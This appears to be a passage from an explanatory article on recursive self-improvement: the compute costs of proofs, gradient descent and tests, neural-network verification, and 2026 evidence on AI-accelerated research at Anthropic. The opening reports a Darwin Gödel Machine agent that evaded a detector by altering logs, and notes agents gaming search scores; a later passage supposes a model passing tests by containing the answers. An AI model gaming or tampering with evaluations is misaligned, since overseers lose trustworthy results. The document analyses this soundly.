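The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the markers didn't have to rewrite the detector, because the detector relied on logs that the agent could change. The protected layer therefore has to include everything the evaluator relies on. The Hyperagents experiments hid the final test tasks from the agents, so the agents couldn't learn the answers. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still game the scores that guided the search.

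Self-modification of this kind is therefore never total. A Gödel machine can in principle rewrite even its proof searcher, but a system that relies on tests has trouble doing the same with its evaluator. Suppose the system uses its current evaluator to check a new one it has proposed. This check can confirm that the new evaluator gives the same verdicts faster, but wherever the two disagree, it counts the new one as wrong, even if the new one is more accurate. To recognise a more accurate evaluator, the system needs outside evidence, such as people's judgements or results from the real world.

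Some researchers are trying to relax this restriction. In preliminary experiments, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents change how the system picks parents, but not how it scores them. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, describes a more ambitious system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which agents and their evaluators improve each other. Its developers call the work preliminary and say that only longer searches will show how far the method can go. Wu and colleagues' theorem wouldn't automatically cover such a system, because each change of evaluator would need its own argument that the new test is valid.

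## What each route costs in compute

Proofs, gradient descent and tests all use computing time that a system could otherwise use for its work. Harder proofs take more computing time to find. Gradient descent takes more when the network is larger or there are more steps, and a test takes more when the improvement it has to detect is smaller.

### Searching for a proof

A Gödel machine begins with a proof searcher based on universal search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. Universal search runs every possible program at once and gives shorter programs more time. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains that a program *l* bits long gets a fraction 2<sup>−*l*</sup> of the total time, so a 3-bit program gets an eighth. If an *l*-bit program needs *f* steps to produce an answer and check it, the search takes at most 2<sup>*l*</sup>·*f* steps.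 The method only makes sense if answers are quick to check, as proofs are.

Schmidhuber applies this to proof techniques, the small programs that write proofs. Each technique *w* has a probability *P*(*w*), which the designer fixes at the start. If there are *K* possible instructions, each instruction added to a technique divides its probability by *K*. The searcher works in phases. In phase *i*, it runs every technique whose probability is at least 2<sup>−*i*</sup> for up to 2<sup>*i*</sup>*P*(*w*) steps, then erases that technique's temporary results.

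Suppose the right technique has probability 1/8 and needs 20 steps. In phase 7 it gets 128 ÷ 8 = 16 steps, which is too few. In phase 8 it gets 32 and finishes. The probabilities of all techniques add up to no more than 1, so the eight phases together take at most 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 510 steps. In general, the search takes fewer than 4*f*/*P*(*w*) steps, not counting cleanup.

The factor 1/*P*(*w*) doesn't depend on how difficult the problem is, so it disappears in O() notation, and Schmidhuber can prove that the searcher has the best possible order. But the factor can be enormous. With 32 instructions to choose from, each one counts as 5 bits, so a technique of 20 instructions is 100 bits long and 1/*P*(*w*) is 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. A supercomputer performing 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second would need about 40,000 years for every step the technique takes.

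Shortening the technique by one bit halves the time needed to find it. The same supercomputer would need about 20 minutes to find a 50-bit technique that runs for a million steps. So the searcher can find very short techniques quickly but has almost no chance of finding even moderately long ones.

Proof search would take far longer without proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. A searcher that tries all strings in order of length must try about 2<sup>1000</sup>, or 10<sup>301</sup>, of them to cover proofs of 1,000 bits. If a 100-bit technique can write a particular 1,000-bit proof, universal search needs only about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many steps as the technique takes.

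Later proofs can take less compute than the first. Schmidhuber suggests keeping each successful technique and devoting half of the next search to techniques that begin with the latest one. If the next proof needs only 20 new bits, the main factor falls from 2<sup>100</sup> to 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. The extra bookkeeping multiplies this by no more than about eight. This method doesn't reduce the compute needed for the first proof.

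### Fixed searchers and their constants

Two earlier designs by Marcus Hutter show how much O() notation can hide. HSEARCH takes any well-defined problem, along with a slow program that solves it, and looks for a faster program. It does three jobs at once:

1. It spends 10% of its time listing proofs that some program always gives the same answers as the original within a stated time limit.
2. It spends 10% calculating those time limits for the present input.
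3. It spends 80% running the program with the lowest limit so far.

Hutter proves that for any program with such a proof and a time limit *t*, HSEARCH takes at most

5*t* + *d* · (time to calculate *t*) + *c*

steps, where *d* and *c* don't depend on the input. (Schmidhuber gives the first factor as just above 1, but Hutter proves 5 and says he could reduce it only to just above 4.) For example, nobody knows whether a program can multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers in about *n*² log *n* steps. If such a program exists and has a proof, HSEARCH is already almost as fast for large enough *n*, even though nobody has found the program.

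The drawback is the size of *c*, which covers the search for the proof. For a proof of *L* bits, *c* is about 40 · 2<sup>*L*+1</sup> · *L*², ignoring another constant factor. For a proof of 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of ordinary text, *c* is about 10<sup>309</sup> steps.

AIXI(t,l) is an agent designed to earn as much reward as possible in an unknown environment. Before it acts, it searches all strings of up to *L* bits for proofs that some program never overestimates its own future reward. In each cycle, it then runs every approved program of at most *l* bits for *t* steps and follows the one that predicts the most reward. Schmidhuber gives the computation time as O(*L*·2<sup>*L*</sup>) for the setup and O(*t*·2<sup>*l*</sup>) for each cycle. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* has *L*² instead of *L* in the setup time, because checking a string takes up to about *L*² steps,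 but the difference is small next to 2<sup>*L*</sup>. If programs can be up to 100 bits long, the agent might have to run about 10<sup>30</sup> of them before each action. The setup usually takes even longer, because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program.

Schmidhuber replies that these designs keep such constants forever because their proof searchers can't change, whereas a Gödel machine can prove that it should replace its searcher with a faster one. Its utility function counts every step, so cutting a constant from 10<sup>1000</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> is a huge improvement, even though the two are equal in O() notation. A Gödel machine can also get by with proving less than HSEARCH, which has to show that a program is correct for every possible input, even if only one input matters.

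This is right in principle, but the machine has to find its first improvement using its original searcher. The reply therefore helps only if a very short proof technique can show that some rewrite is useful. Improving the searcher is also the kind of rewrite that Löb's theorem makes hardest to justify.

### Proofs about neural networks

In most current AI systems, the weights of a neural network determine what the system does, so a proof that a change is useful would have to cover the network's behaviour. Researchers have studied the much easier problem of proving that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in some range.

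Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. If we know which state each unit is in, the network reduces to additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, and a verifier can check it quickly. But *n* units have up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which puts it in a large class of equally hard problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

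Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases, active and inactive, only when it has to, which for many units is never. It was tested on 45 networks from a prototype system that warns aircraft about collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so there were up to 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, combinations of cases. Reluplex could still prove, for instance, that the networks always report no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away.

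Verifiers also save time by calculating limits for each layer instead of exact values. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example of the precision this loses. Let *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> be between −1 and 1. Then *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> are both between −2 and 2. Adding the two expressions gives 2*x*<sub>1</sub>, which is also between −2 and 2. A verifier that stores only the two ranges, and not the fact that both depend on *x*<sub>1</sub>, calculates that the sum is between −4 and 4. That is true but too loose to prove much, and the looseness builds up from layer to layer. Better methods keep track of these dependencies but use far more memory, which in practice limits the size of network they can handle.

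The network sizes in the 2026 verification competition give an idea of the current limits. The largest network had 138 million weights, and some of the questions about it concerned changes to a single pixel (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Another set of problems used two vision transformers, which are image models built somewhat like language models. Because transformers are hard to verify, its proposers had cut these down to two or three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 weights. The task was to determine whether changing every pixel value by up to 1/255 could change the network's answer.

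Many verifiers also assume that networks compute with exact numbers, but real computers round them. A Gödel machine's axioms describe its actual hardware, so its proofs would have to account for rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examined tools that verify a network's code as it runs, and found that networks of 64 to 512 units were near the tools' limit.

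Language models are also hard to verify because they have so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a text of only ten tokens can be written in 10<sup>50</sup> ways. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model and look at its answers may have to try every one. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier that works on models with 4 to 70 billion weights, but it solves an easier problem. It checks every response whose probability is above a chosen limit and skips the rest.

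All these properties are far simpler than a target theorem, which here would be the claim that new weights will bring more reward than the old ones over the rest of the system's life. So for now, improvement by proof is more realistic for the ordinary code around a network than for the network itself.

### What the seL4 proof took

Proofs about ordinary code can be very large too. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small central part of an operating system) whose developers proved that its code does what its specification says. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C code, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) puts the proof at about 165,000 lines, or about 19 for every line of code.

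*ProofPeer* (Obua, Fleuriot and colleagues, 2014) lists 17 people who worked on seL4 between 2004 and 2009. Estimates of the total effort range from 11 person-years (*Context-Free Language Theory Formalization*, 2015) to 22 (*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems*, 2026), perhaps because they count different parts of the work. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives 12 person-years at about $350 per line of code, or roughly $3 million in total.

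For a system that keeps changing, the work of updating a proof matters more than the work of writing the first one. When the seL4 team added one new feature, repairing the proof took about a person-year. A system that rewrote itself every week would need 52 such repairs a year.

Longer specifications make this worse. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of this kind of work, reports that proof length grows with the square of statement length, and that effort grows linearly with proof length. A statement ten times as long would then take about a hundred times the effort. Splitting the system into ten parts and verifying each separately would reduce this to about ten times, if the parts are independent.

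One proof can also cover many changes. CompCert is a compiler whose proof of correctness takes up 32,000 of its 42,000 lines. It rewrites other programs without needing a new proof for each one. A self-improving system could likewise prove once that a *type* of rewrite is safe.

People wrote these proofs, so the figures are in years of work instead of steps of computation. They show how long useful proofs can be, and universal search would have no realistic chance of finding a proof that long.

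### The price of a gradient

A gradient needs no search. The software follows a fixed recipe, and engineers can work out the cost before they start.

Take again the toy network that predicts *a*·*x* + *b*, with both weights at 1, an input of 2 and a right answer of 7. Testing the weights one at a time would take a billion runs for a billion weights. Backpropagation gets all the slopes together by working backwards from the loss:

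1. The prediction is 3, so the error is −4. The loss is the square of the error, so its slope with respect to the prediction is 2 × (−4) = −8.
2. Raising *b* by 1 raises the prediction by 1, so the slope for *b* is −8.
3. Raising *a* by 1 raises the prediction by *x*, which is 2, so the slope for *a* is −16.

Both slopes use the −8 from the first step. In a network with many layers, the software works backward one layer at a time and reuses the slopes from the layer it has just finished, so it doesn't start over for each weight.

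We can count the operations. When a language model reads a token, each weight multiplies one number and adds the result to a sum, which is 2 FLOP. On the way back, each weight takes part in two calculations of the same kind, one for its own slope and one for the slopes of the layer before. That is 4 more FLOP. The gradient therefore costs about three times as much as running the network once, however many weights there are. This gives a rule of thumb:

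training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other, which becomes important for long texts. Backpropagation also needs extra memory to store the intermediate results from the forward pass.

For example, a Transformer with 1.3 billion weights that trains on 100 billion tokens, the scale used in the experiments with Hope, needs 6 × 1.3 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>11</sup> = 7.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. A machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second could do this in nine days. If each step uses half a million tokens, training takes 200,000 steps of about four seconds each.

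The largest training runs need far more compute. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model with 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion training tokens, for which the rule gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, matching Meta's reported figure. In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, its largest estimate at the time, though newer models may have used more. For each step of a 100-bit proof technique, universal search would still use about 2,500 times as many operations as Grok 4's training run.

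Gradient descent takes much more compute when it is used to improve the training method, because each update to the method can involve many ordinary training steps. Metz and colleagues used 120 million core-hours in all to train their group of optimisers, while Celo2 needed only 4.5 GPU-hours because the tasks it trained on were tiny.

### The price of a test

The cost of a test depends mainly on the size of the improvement. Suppose a system runs its old and new versions on the same *n* cases, with scores between 0 and 1. Let μ be the true average gain. The designer chooses α, the highest acceptable chance of adopting a change that brings no gain, and β, the highest acceptable chance of missing a gain of μ. Wu and colleagues show that one test with a fixed number of cases is large enough if

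*n* > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

With α at 5% and β at 10% (90% power), the bracket squared is about 10.55, so *n* has to be about 21/μ². Detecting a gain of 0.1, or 10 percentage points, takes about 2,100 paired trials, and detecting a gain of 0.01 takes about 211,000. A gain one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many trials because random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials.

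A system that wants to limit its errors over a whole lifetime has to use a smaller α at each attempt. This adds much less to the cost, as the formula shows for the error levels that Wu and colleagues often use, with a total budget of 5%:

| True gain | Single test at 5% | 10th attempt | 100th attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,100 | 3,700 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 211,000 | 368,000 | 503,000 |
| 0.001 | 21 million | 37 million | 50 million |

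The formula gives a number of trials that is always enough, but a better test can often use fewer. If every trial is a clear win or loss, a standard calculation gives about 850 trials for a gain of 0.1, instead of 2,100. But Wu and colleagues calculated that with at most 512 such trials, at the level for the tenth attempt, even the best possible test would detect a gain of 0.1 less than 15% of the time.

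How much compute 211,000 trials take depends on what a trial is. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with image classifiers, training took about four hours on one graphics card, while the 25,000 comparisons for each decision took about half a minute. The two decisions together took less than half a percent of the training time.

Testing a training method takes more compute, because each paired trial requires two new training runs. In the same experiment, training one copy further took about 23 minutes. At that rate, 2,100 pairs would take 68 days on the same card, and 211,000 pairs would take almost 19 years. The actual time could be much shorter, since the formula allows for scores anywhere between 0 and 1, while repeated training runs often end within a point or so of each other.

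Some changes are impossible to test in time. Schmidhuber points out that if a machine's goal is its total reward over its whole life, fully testing one program uses up that life. A proof could show beforehand whether a change would increase the reward, which is the best argument for spending compute on finding one. In practice, people test such changes for a shorter time and hope the results will last.

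### When a proof pays for itself

Suppose a system still has *R* units of compute to spend, and some rewrite would save a fraction *s* of it. Finding the proof costs *C*. If the system doesn't look for the proof, it spends *R*. If it does, it spends *C* on the search and then (1 − *s*)*R* on the same work. The search is worthwhile if

*C* + (1 − *s*)*R* < *R*, which means *C* < *sR*.

Searching for a proof that a self-modification is worthwhile reduces total compute if the search uses less compute, *C*, than *sR*, where *R* is the compute the system would otherwise still use and *s* is the fraction of it that the modification saves. The same condition applies if the budget is fixed at *R* and the goal is to do as much work as possible, because the search leaves *R* − *C* and each remaining unit does 1/(1 − *s*) times as much work.

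For a training run of 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a rewrite that saves 1% justifies a search of up to 3.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. If the proof technique takes a million steps, universal search can use that compute to find only techniques of up to about 58 bits, or 11 instructions from a set of 32. A rewrite that saved half the run would raise the limit to 64 bits. Each doubling of the compute saved raises the limit by only one bit, so a blind search for a long technique would use more compute than it saves, even for a very large training run.

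The rule assumes that the system knows *C* in advance, and usually it doesn't. If a search that uses *C* FLOP has a probability *q* of finding a proof, the condition becomes *C* < *qsR*. With a 10% chance of success, the 1% saving justifies a search of only 3.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The system has to apply the rule before it searches, because the target theorem doesn't count compute already used.

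A test often takes less compute than a proof. A system can time a new routine for a minute to find out whether it is faster. A proof adds assurance that the routine gives the right answer in cases the test didn't include. If a tested change still has a probability *e* of causing a loss *D*, a proof that rules out this loss is worth up to *eD* more than the test. That isn't much if *e* is 1% and the worst result is a wasted day of training. But if the change could damage the system's only means of repair, *D* might include everything the system has left to gain.

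### What AI-written proofs change

Universal search is so slow because it starts with no information about which instructions are likely to be useful. A language model trained on many proofs has much of this information, which in Schmidhuber's terms raises *P*(*w*).

Guidance from a model can greatly increase the chance of generating the right technique. With 32 possible instructions and no guidance, each instruction in a 20-instruction technique has a probability of 1/32, so the whole technique has a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. If a model gives the right instruction a probability of 50% each time, that rises to about 1 in a million. At 90%, it is about 1 in 8. Each attempt takes more compute, because the model has to run for every instruction. With 405 billion weights, that is about 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP for 20 instructions. A million attempts take about 1.7 × 10<sup>19</sup>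 FLOP, or 17 seconds on a machine performing 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. The proof would then depend partly on gradient descent, which trained the model.

The guide doesn't have to be reliable, because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) notes that language models have learned the proof patterns of widely used verification tools but are unsuitable as verifiers on their own. With a checker, a bad suggestion wastes only the time it took to produce and check.

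In mathematics this combination already works well. *Seed-Prover* (2025) reports that ByteDance's system fully proved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For software, *VERINA* (2025) is a set of tasks in which a model writes a program, specifies what it should do and proves that it does it. With one attempt at each, the best model wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks, a sound and complete specification for 51.0%, and a successful proof for 3.6%. Newer models probably do much better, but in these tests proving a program correct was much harder than writing it.

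AI can also write the verifiers. Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to build a neural network verifier called vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe. The organisers score each verifier's verdicts and don't require a proof that the verifier itself is correct. A right verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. When verifiers disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it. This is sensible for a competition, but a system that rewrites itself would need stronger assurance, because one wrong verdict could let through a bad change that affects everything that follows.

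Better guides would help most with code that has a clear purpose. If AI could repair a proof like that of seL4 in an afternoon instead of a person-year, *C* would fall so far that proofs would be worth doing even for small savings. The obvious candidates in AI development are the programs that multiply matrices, move data between machines and save copies of a model. For these, it would be nearly enough to prove that the new version gives the same result faster.

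But someone still has to write down what "better" means. *Selene* (2024) tested language models on writing proofs for seL4 and supplied the specifications. A system that improves itself in new ways would have to write its own specifications. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that a checker such as Lean's confirms the proofs of whatever statements a model writes, but doesn't confirm that they are the right statements or that they cover every case. For example, an AI might correctly prove that its new version scores higher on a certain file of test questions, but only because the new version contains the answers.

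For many goals, nobody knows how to write the statement a Gödel machine would have to prove. To prove that one research assistant is more helpful than another, the machine would need a formula for helpfulness, which nobody has, and axioms about the people the assistant is supposed to help. A faster prover wouldn't supply either. Tests and gradient descent require less, because people can judge whether an example is helpful without being able to define helpfulness.

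### The three routes side by side

| | Proof | Gradient descent | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one change | With universal search, up to about 4/*P*(*w*) times the steps of the proof technique; usually unknown beforehand | About 6 FLOP per weight per token; easy to calculate beforehand | About 21/μ² paired trials at a 5% error level and 90% power |
| What makes it expensive | Long proof techniques, and statements about large networks | The number of steps | Small gains, and trials that are themselves training runs |
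| Guarantee | Changing now is better than waiting, if what the axioms prove is true | A short enough step lowers the measured loss, on the data used to calculate the slope | A change that brings no gain has at most a 5% chance of passing |
| Required knowledge | Axioms for the hardware, the environment and the goal | A loss with slopes, and training data | A score, and fresh cases that the system can't influence |

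## AI that builds AI in 2026, and how fast the cycle can turn

AI companies build new models with gradient descent and tests, and by 2026 their existing models were doing part of the work. One turn of the cycle goes roughly like this:

1. People choose what to work on, and AI agents help them write code, prepare training data and run experiments.
2. Gradient descent trains a new model with that code and data.
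3. The company tests the new model, and people decide whether to keep it. If they do, it helps with the next turn.

No step requires a proof that the successor is better. Under Schmidhuber's rule, the cycle would stop after step 2, because nobody knows how to write the target theorem for a language model, let alone prove it.

AI was already doing parts of this cycle several years ago. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentions AI that found better rules for training networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. Models now do more of step 1, but it is harder to establish whether this makes the whole cycle faster.

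### From more code to more research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic reported that this rate had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude models started running code instead of only suggesting it for engineers to copy. It rose faster in 2026, when the models could work alone for longer. Claude writes much of this code, and engineers direct and review its work.

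Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if the new lines are as good and as compact as the old ones, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, but others at METR disagree.

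As a rough model, suppose a team's research output is proportional to the square root of the code it writes times the square root of its other work, such as reading and planning. If the team writes eight times as much code and does the same amount of other work, its research output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If half of that code is worthless, the team has four times as much useful code and its research output only doubles. The result depends heavily on the assumed quality of the code, which nobody outside the company can check.

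In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. The gap makes sense because producing three times as many charts adds little value if nobody needed the extra ones. When asked the same question about each year, respondents estimated that AI increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027.

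Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain doesn't give the company an equal gain.

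Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. On one straightforward reading, the claim means that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up to have its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The article considers a gain that large very unlikely. An engineer who writes code ten times as fast could easily have a smaller overall gain.

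### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company's pace of progress is a better measure than its employees' impressions. The most thorough attempt to measure that pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

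According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times that pace.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

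The interval doesn't include every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the lower figure might be because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies do.

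The estimate also relies on models that outsiders can't examine. Using only released models, a sceptic could argue there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but thinks the results from unreleased models rule out that reading.

The choice of scale matters too. Ord gives the example of computer chess, which has improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale. Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so a program that gains 100 points every year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 every year. The same progress is linear in Elo points but exponential in odds. "Twice as fast" therefore refers to points on this index, and the change of pace could be larger or smaller on another reasonable scale.

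### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Anthropic used more computing power in 2026 than before, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode adapted as an article, Luisa Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

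If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. AI would therefore multiply the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. This assumes that the effects of AI and the other causes add together, which they may not. For example, new data might be useful only because AI can process it, and then the two effects can't be separated.

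Readers have to take the 80% largely on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even METR and Anthropic's own researchers, who had that evidence, were unsure how to interpret it, because much of it had several plausible explanations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a real reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public with METR's judgement instead of a result that others can reproduce.

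METR listed reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make 2026 look fast by comparison. But progress could also speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it planned to have stronger protection against theft of its models and monitoring throughout its AI development. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but "not yet" to twice the old pace.

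Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so the evidence cannot support a firm "not yet".

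Anthropic's later estimates were in the same range. The documents it published with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave speed-ups of at least 1.5 times and about 1.7 times. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. After reading the later assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. If the threshold counts only the speed-up caused by AI, the rough calculation above gives 1.7, which is short of 2. If it counts the company's whole pace, the figure is 1.9 or 2, which is at the threshold.

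METR (2026) had raised related objections in May, when it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey in the report was weak evidence, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration without full automation. By November, METR's estimate suggested that such an acceleration was under way.

### Which definitions the evidence meets

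Anthropic's cycle easily qualifies as recursive self-improvement (RSI) if any feedback from models to their successors counts, but not if RSI requires full autonomy. METR's interviewees said that research advances mainly with AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. OpenAI has said its goal for March 2028 is an AI researcher that can advance deep learning.

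The three conditions are harder to apply. If the system is the whole company, including its people, it causes its own changes and raises a stated measure. METR's estimate also suggests that the company has become better at improving its models, and that AI is the main reason. But nobody has run a swap test, which would give one team the models of October 2026 and an equally good team the models of October 2025, with the same starting point and computing budget, and compare the successors they built.

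The evidence doesn't establish self-sustaining acceleration either. A company that moves from one steady pace to another twice as fast has accelerated only once. Self-sustaining acceleration would require each better model to raise the pace again, and a single bend in a noisy trend line is too little evidence to tell whether that will happen.

### Source code and weights

This cycle differs from the classic picture of RSI, in which Yudkowsky's seed AI would rewrite its own source code. That picture was a main reason to expect that AI could go from human level to far above it before people had time to react.

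Many people doubt that this picture applies to deep learning. A language model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody wrote line by line, and they don't come in labelled parts that an engineer, or the model itself, could take out and improve. To produce a better model, an AI would normally have to train one, which takes a great deal of money and time. These sceptics still expect AI to help build better AI, but they think each round will be too expensive for a sudden takeoff.

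The main reply is that an AI's equivalent of source code is its architecture, training code and data, rather than its weights. People write or choose these, and training turns them into weights, much as a compiler turns source code into machine instructions. Programmers usually improve a word processor by changing its source code and compiling it again, rather than by editing its machine instructions. An AI that writes better training code is doing the equivalent, and the code that Claude writes at Anthropic includes work of this kind.

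This reply seems right about where to look for self-improvement, but the comparison also supports the sceptics. Compiling a program usually takes seconds or minutes, while training a large model takes weeks or months. A programmer can often tell from the source what the compiled program will do, but engineers have to train and test a model to find out what it can do. An AI that changes its "source" may therefore have to wait a long time to learn whether the change helped.

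Some people think an AI could skip training and edit the weights directly, by learning to predict the effects of such edits as AI systems learned to predict how proteins fold. It would have to do this with less compute than gradient descent, which would be hard because backpropagation already takes little compute to find the slopes for all the weights. Backpropagation also uses real examples, and an AI that guessed the changes without any would have nothing to correct it.

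Sceptics also argue that improving the source may gain very little. METR's estimate counts against this, because Anthropic's pace roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. The doubling is uncertain, though, and the redactions hide which improvements caused it. The gains may also shrink as researchers use up the best ideas.

### The strength of the feedback

Economists have a way to ask whether better AI would outrun ideas that are getting harder to find. Ord explains it with an equation by the economist Charles Jones from 1995:

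rate of progress = δ · *L*<sup>λ</sup> · *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* the amount of research labour and δ the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress. The exponent β is above 0 and allows for ideas becoming harder to find.

Now let *A* measure how efficiently AI uses computing power, and suppose AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the available compute *C* times *A*, and the equation becomes

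rate of progress = δ · *C*<sup>λ</sup> · *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>.

With *C* fixed, each doubling of *A* takes less time than the last only if λ is larger than β. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so the exponent of *A* is 1.2. Doubling *A* then multiplies the rate of progress by 2<sup>1.2</sup>, or about 2.3, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. If β is 0.8 instead, the exponent is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

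No one has measured these numbers accurately enough to say which case applies. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two METR researchers and seven other economists estimate the overall strength of the feedback by breaking it into separate effects. The most uncertain effect is how much faster people and AI find better algorithms when they have a more capable model. The two METR researchers say their estimates are very loose and a first draft, and they want AI companies to publish more of the relevant data.

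A favourable exponent would still not guarantee an intelligence explosion. In this equation *A* measures efficiency, so rapid growth in *A* means an enormous amount of AI labour of the same kind. Ord points out that even unlimited compute might not make today's methods work well in areas where no algorithm can judge an answer. For example, running a million copies of an AI that negotiates poorly might not produce better negotiation.

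### Generation time

These equations treat progress as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, a company has to finish training a model before the model can help with its successor. Ord calls the time for one full cycle the generation time, and shows that it changes what kinds of growth are possible.

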